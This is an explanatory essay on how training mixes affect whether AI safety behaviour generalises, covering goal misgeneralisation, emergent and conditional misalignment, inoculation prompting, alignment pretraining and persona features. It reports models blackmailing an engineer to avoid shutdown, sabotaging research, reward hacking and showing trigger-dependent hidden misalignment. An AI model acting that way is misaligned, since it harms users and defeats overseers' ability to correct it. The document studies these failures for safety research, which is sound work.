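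Irrelevant objects can influence even an agent that understands its instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed a language model in a grid where it had to collect a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, and the model succeeded every time. Removing the door made the key useless, but the key's presence still systematically influenced the model's behaviour. One plausible reason is that keys are usually worth collecting in the games and stories described in the model's pretraining text. If so, the relevant training mix includes that text.

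### Commands for tasks that training left out

Goal-conditioned policies are appealing partly because users can give them commands that never occurred in training. Yang, Lin and colleagues call generalising to such commands a fundamental challenge for agents that learn from fixed datasets, and one that researchers had not yet studied well (*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, 2023). The challenge may be greater when the agent must also carry out the new task safely.

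Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour transfers less well to new tasks than behaviour that ignores safety, because it depends on the task in a more complicated way. They consider two kinds of safety, avoiding known dangers and coping with disturbances. In their experiments, a student network learns to imitate a teacher on a set of training tasks, and they measure how closely it matches that teacher on other tasks. Some teachers take safety into account and others ignore it.

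The argument relies on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how steep a function can be. For a function f that turns a task description into behaviour, it is the largest possible ratio between a change in behaviour and the change in description that produced it:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{z_1\neq z_2}\frac{\lVert f(z_1)-f(z_2)\rVert}{\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert}$$

Imagine a drone that has to fly to a target 10 metres ahead and x metres to the right, where a negative x means left. Halfway there, a no-go zone extends 1 metre to each side of the centre line. A teacher that ignores the zone flies straight to the target, so it passes the halfway point x/2 metres to the right of the centre line. A safe teacher goes round the zone on the target's side, 1.5 metres from the centre line.

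| Target, x | Halfway position, unsafe teacher | Halfway position, safe teacher |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two middle targets differ by 0.2. The unsafe teacher's position changes by 0.1 metres between them, a ratio of 0.5. The safe teacher's position changes by 3 metres, a ratio of 15, and this ratio grows without limit as the two targets get closer to the centre line.

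Suppose a student trains only on the targets at −2 and 2, matches its teacher exactly on both, and interpolates linearly between them for any other target. For a target at 1, the student of the unsafe teacher passes the halfway point at 0.5, just as its teacher would. The student of the safe teacher passes it at 0.75, inside the no-go zone, when it should pass at 1.5. The designers can therefore infer very little about this student's safety on the new target from its perfect imitation in training.

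### What the theorem establishes

Slutzky and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple control problem. The state of a system changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t$$

where x is the state, u is the action and w is a disturbance. The matrix A determines how much of the current state carries over, B determines how strongly actions affect it, and D does the same for disturbances. The task is a matrix Q that says how costly each departure from the target state is, and a fixed matrix R gives the cost of acting. The best action is a matrix K times the current state, and K depends on the task. K_unsafe(Q) is best for random disturbances that average zero. K_safe(Q) is best when the disturbances are as harmful as possible within a fixed limit.

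Under several technical conditions, the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa^{3}}{\lVert A\rVert\left(2+4\lVert B\rVert^{2}\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\right)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Double bars denote the size of a matrix. κ is a number between 0 and 1 that is highest when the part of the state that persists most is also the part that actions affect most strongly and with the least penalty. With κ = 1, ‖A‖ = 0.1, ‖B‖ = 0.3 and ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, the fraction is about 4.2, so the safe function is at least four times as steep at its steepest point. With ‖A‖ = 0.25 and ‖B‖ = 0.9, the fraction is about 0.76, and the theorem does not guarantee that the safe function is steeper. But in simulations, Slutzky and colleagues consistently estimated a higher Lipschitz constant for the safe function, even when this fraction was below 1 or the technical conditions did not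 hold.

The theorem concerns steepness, and the link between steepness and poor generalisation comes from earlier research. The Lipschitz constant also measures only the steepest part of a function. If the function is very steep in one small region and almost flat elsewhere, a student would still do well on most new tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem of how large the effect is in practice.

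### The quadcopter and the customer records

In the quadcopter experiment, a simulated four-rotor aircraft had two seconds to fly to a target. The students trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another coped with a force of up to 20% of the aircraft's weight in the most harmful direction. The cubes stayed in the same places for every target, but the students did not receive a map of them. Slutzky and colleagues repeated the procedure with eight random seeds and kept only the runs in which the students fitted their training data almost perfectly.

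The customer-management experiment trained Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, to create and update records through a simulated web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, a much larger model, which received seven safety rules in one version of the experiment and none in the other. For example, the rules required it to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn the user before entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student never received the rules, so it had to learn them from the teacher's behaviour. It trained on 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account with a name and a phone number, and was then tested on six others.

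The table gives the average imitation errors, along with those for the control problem when students learned from a finite set of examples. For the control problem and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the percentage of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

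| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | unsafe | 0.014% | 0.34% |
| Control problem | safe | 0.022% | 40% |
| Quadcopter | unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Quadcopter | safe, avoids cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | safe, handles disturbances | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Customer records | unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

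On the training tasks, safe and unsafe teachers were about equally easy to imitate. On new targets, the quadcopter's error was about six times as high with the teacher that avoided cubes as with the unsafe one, and nearly eight times as high with the teacher that handled disturbances. For customer records, moving to new tasks raised the error by about 1 percentage point with the unsafe teacher and 9 points with the safe one.

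These errors do not measure how often the students were unsafe. A quadcopter can depart from its teacher's actions without entering a cube, or enter one because of a small departure at the wrong moment. In the customer-management task, the teacher's warnings were written messages, so a student's correct warning in different words still counted as an error. This could account for part of the gap on new tasks, where the wording is probably harder to predict. A count of broken rules would be more informative, and the benchmark already includes programs that can check for them.

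The results also don't show how much of the difficulty would remain if the student received the rules along with the task. "Create an account" is a coarse description of what the safe teacher was doing, in the sense that concerned Starace. Repeating the experiment with both students given the full rules would show how much of the gap comes from the missing rules.

### Failed imitation and wrong goals

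A student that imitates its teacher badly on a new task may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have lost its competence. If the customer-management agent enters an eight-digit phone number without giving a warning and then completes the record correctly, it behaves as if its goal were to complete records regardless of the rules. If it warns about the wrong field and then doesn't save the record, it has lost competence.

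Slutzky and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they trained a safe and an unsafe teacher for the same tasks. They could compare the safe teacher's student with both teachers on new tasks. Actions that closely matched the unsafe teacher's would suggest goal misgeneralisation, while actions that matched neither teacher's would mean the student had simply failed to extend what it learned. The drone student in the example matched neither teacher, since it passed the halfway point at 0.75 metres, compared with 0.5 for the unsafe teacher and 1.5 for the safe one.

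The CoinRun agent's training mix had no distinguishing tasks, whereas the safe teacher's students trained on many situations in which ignoring safety meant failing to match the teacher. In the customer-management tasks, each field that could hold an invalid value had a 40% chance of holding one. A mix can therefore contain plenty of distinguishing tasks and still not teach the agent how to behave safely on a new task.

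Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training tasks of the same kind may not be enough to solve this. The location of the new tasks matters as well as their number. In the drone example, extra targets near −2 and 2 would teach the student almost nothing, while targets at −0.1 and 0.1 would reveal the sudden change between them. Slutzky and colleagues suggest instead learning representations of tasks that make the link to safe behaviour simpler. If the drone's description also included which side of the centre line the target is on, written as −1 or 1, the safe halfway position would be 1.5 times that number, and a student could learn the rule from two targets.

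## Training mixes for language models

A language model's training mix is both joint and sequential, because each stage combines many kinds of task and the stages follow one another. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very wide range of sources. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning. Only some of the tasks involve a reward.

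The small-world findings are harder to test in language models. Researchers can't list everything in a model's training data, and they mostly count harmful answers instead of recording which of two objects an agent reaches first. They call a model misaligned when it behaves in ways its designers don't want, such as deceiving or threatening people. This behaviour may come from a wrong goal, but it may also come from a habit or from imitating a character.

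### A narrow task with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after this training, 20% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt evoked a coding context.

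The fine-tuning examples themselves contained the bad code, so this is not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. But the mix was similarly ambiguous, because its examples fit "write insecure code when given a coding task" and "harm the user, whatever the request" equally well. It included no examples from outside coding that would distinguish the two, and the model partly learned the broader one.

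Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither set produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code was not enough by itself to cause the effect. When the user asks for insecure code, following the request explains the answers as well as malice does.

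It is less clear why the model learned a broad tendency when a narrow one would have fitted the data. Dubiński and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and others that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct representations inside a model, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. This looks similar to image classifiers' preference for simple rules, though it would be hard to define a measure of simplicity for whole patterns of behaviour.

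MacDiarmid and colleagues observed a similar spread in reinforcement learning that resembled the production training of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their models learned reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, and also became misaligned in other settings. Unlike in CoinRun, the original fault lay in the reward, but the safety training meant to correct it penalised misconduct only in chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, while up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

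### What benign data leaves in place

A natural remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues first tested this with recipes. They had a language model write 3,000 fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 3,000 harmless recipes without fish, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Afterwards they asked each model eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

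GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at any of these shares. But when the poisonous recipes made up 20% of the mix, it sometimes gave misaligned answers to questions that did not ask for recipes. The rates were low, at 8.7% for a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% for one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) to format the answer as Python code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the eight questions and three training runs per mix.

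| Model | No system prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

An audit of the mix helps explain this pattern. Let s be the share of bad examples, and suppose for simplicity that a model's loss is 1 on each example where its answer would differ from the example's, and 0 on the rest.

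| Conduct | Loss on bad examples | Loss on benign examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| good everywhere | 1 | 0 | s |
| bad everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 − s |
| bad only where the prompt resembles the bad examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Benign examples penalise a model that behaves badly everywhere, and a mix with 10% benign examples was enough to make GPT-4o look aligned on ordinary questions. Benign data of a different kind does not penalise the third pattern, however much is added. This pattern resembles a conditional goal that the mix never tested. Similarly, the ten arithmetic examples given to Gopher never tested what it would do when there were no unknowns.

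This condition is also far less contrived than "red, except in new places". A model can fit both kinds of example in these mixes only by distinguishing them, so training rewards it for detecting the cue. It is still uncertain how widely the cue applies. A model could poison fish recipes and do nothing else wrong, but the mix contained no harmless conversations about the sea, so training did not penalise broader misbehaviour. Adding such conversations would be a sensible test of this explanation, though it might leave a narrower condition in place.

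The audit does not explain why, on some questions, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, even though the average over all questions rose steadily.

When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign conversations, 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, compared with 22% to 25% after joint training. The 0.41% was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, so some effect of the first stage survived, as early values did in Brown and Young's mazes. Sequential and joint training used different amounts of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

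### Explaining the bad examples away

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the mix but adds an instruction that makes them look acceptable, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when given that instruction. In one test, the fine-tuning data contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

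Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with a system prompt to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the effect when they tested the model without a system prompt. When they restored the training prompt, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. A prompt never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, so the trigger depended partly on words shared with the training prompt rather than on the instruction's meaning. The trigger also varied between runs. With a prompt to be funny when role-playing, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

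Training on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes had a hidden effect of the same kind. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers that another model had written. The effect was weaker in conditions closer to reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it had generated itself, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the training prompt, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. Including written reasoning in the training examples also weakened the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. This may be why inoculation worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that it reduced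 misalignment by 75% to 90%, though they did not test their models with the inoculation prompt in place. Developers may still benefit from all of these remedies, because they lower the overall rate of misconduct. But developers can no longer judge the model by ordinary questions, since they would have to guess the right cue to find the misconduct that remains.

### Advice on dilemmas and training on the test

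Anthropic's researchers tried to compose a training mix that instils good conduct. Their test scenarios gave a model a job, a strong goal and an unethical way to reach that goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes chose the unethical option. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so a model could earn as much reward by learning to behave well only in chats as by learning to behave well in general.

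They used supervised fine-tuning to try several ways of filling the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The last column gives the average misalignment rate over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens (pieces of text) | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| scenarios like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
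| the same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma and has to act. Training on the advice data still worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misconduct, where training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same weakness. It was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

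In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, making the advice data unlike the test did little by itself, and most of the benefit on this test depended on what the answers contained. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no added data.

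One plausible reason is that explanations exclude more possible rules than actions do. A transcript in which the model declines to blackmail someone fits both "act ethically" and "decline when an email reveals a convenient secret". In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to predict every word of the answer. If the answer explains why blackmail would be wrong, a model with the narrow rule predicts that explanation badly, so the same scenario better distinguishes the two rules. Kutasov and colleagues likewise think that reasons matter more than demonstrations alone, but they say they lack a full explanation of their results.

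More varied training situations also helped. In a further reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the safety tasks. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Performance on the blackmail-type scenarios still improved faster, by a small but significant margin. With this change, tools were no longer absent from all of the safety training.

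Researchers disagree, even within Anthropic, about whether alignment training usually generalises this well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more hopeful results. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the targeted failure on a benchmark not used in the search, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out methods that worked on only one kind of test. Reducing a targeted failure on a wider test is also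 easier than reducing failures that nobody targeted, which is where Kutasov and colleagues' test-like data fell short.

### What pretraining contributes

If post-training does not cover a situation, the model may fall back on what it learned from pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning a base model (one that has only been pretrained) on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems significantly reduced the misalignment rate, even though the stories did not concern blackmail. A larger collection of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

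Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on a different mix of about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and one used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a series of scenarios. They had written synthetic documents about 2,671 of these scenarios and held back another 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over.

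| Pretraining mix | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| 1% documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row shows the strongest result. Documents about good conduct changed the model's choices in situations they did not describe, and did so more effectively than filtering. The evidence for harm from documents about bad conduct is much weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 51% could reflect indecision as much as bad intent, and the held-out questions showed no increase. The error bars also reflect only changes in prompt wording, not variation between training runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

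The effects of early training persisted after all four models went through identical post-training. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. They also found that adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so developers would not have to start from scratch.

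The gap between the two stages also matters here. Post-training slightly worsened the model that had read about aligned AI. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with users who ask for something harmful, whereas the test scenarios dealt with an AI that is itself deceptive or seeks power.

Pretraining may also explain why a useless key influenced OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received each grid as text. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, so it had no detectable bias towards particular positions, unlike many of the maze agents. With the useless key present, the model reached its goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When one of two equally short paths to the goal had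 a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

The effect is weak, since about 97% of moves in the grids with the useless key were optimal. The researchers prompted the model without training it on grids, and the link with keys in games is their conjecture. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on stories in which keys are useful, useless or harmful, then compare how often each copy picks up the key.

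### Goals, personas or habits

Personas can explain many of these results without reference to goals. A persona is a character, such as a helpful assistant or a film villain, whose typical conduct a model can reproduce. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, insecure code is evidence about what sort of character is speaking. A character who sabotages a user's program might well praise Nazis too, which would explain why such a narrow mix has broad effects.

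Studies of models' internal activations support this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in a model's activations that grows stronger as the share of incorrect answers in the fine-tuning mix rises. The increase is visible at a share of only 5%, so the feature might help developers detect bad data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training that made four open models misaligned also strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and similar interventions brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Stories of villains and domination recurred in the web documents that best matched these features.

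These interventions show that the features influence the model's behaviour. They do not rule out goals, because a model that simulates a villain may competently pursue the villain's goals. Kutasov and colleagues quote a blackmail transcript in which the model, instructed to serve American interests, reasons that it must prevent its shutdown because it could not serve them afterwards. A model that has this goal could reason this way, but so could one that is simulating a character in a thriller.

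A third possibility is a set of habits tied to context, with neither a stable goal nor a coherent character behind them. The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when testers change one part of the blackmail scenario and keep the rest:

| Change to the scenario | Stable goal of avoiding shutdown | Villain persona | Habit tied to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| blackmail can no longer prevent the shutdown | blackmail stops | blackmail may continue, out of spite | blackmail continues |
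| a harmless method would prevent the shutdown more reliably | the model switches to it | the model may still choose blackmail | blackmail continues |
| the AI has another name and character, with the same incentives | little change | conduct changes with the character | changes only if the name was a cue |
| the wording or format changes, with the same meaning | little change | little change | conduct changes |

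The existing evidence bears mostly on the last two rows. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a version of the research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. That fits the persona account, though the name could also be a simple cue for habits learned in safety training. Dubiński and colleagues found triggers that are harder to reconcile with a single persona, since a formatting instruction should not make a helpful assistant malicious. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which combine the two accounts. A narrow cue selects the character, which then misbehaves across many topics.

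The first two changes would be more informative about goals, because they test whether the model changes its methods to reach the same goal. Testers would need to confirm that the model understood the change, and its written reasoning may not be enough to show this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which is one reason to examine activations directly.

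If personas explain most of a language model's conduct, developers composing a training mix should ask what sort of character would produce each group of examples, and they could reasonably add stories about admirable AI systems. If models acquire goals of their own from reinforcement learning, developers also need tasks in which pursuing those goals loses reward. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training already instils goals beyond producing plausible text. It also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like, which would make the maze experiments a better guide to language models than they are now.
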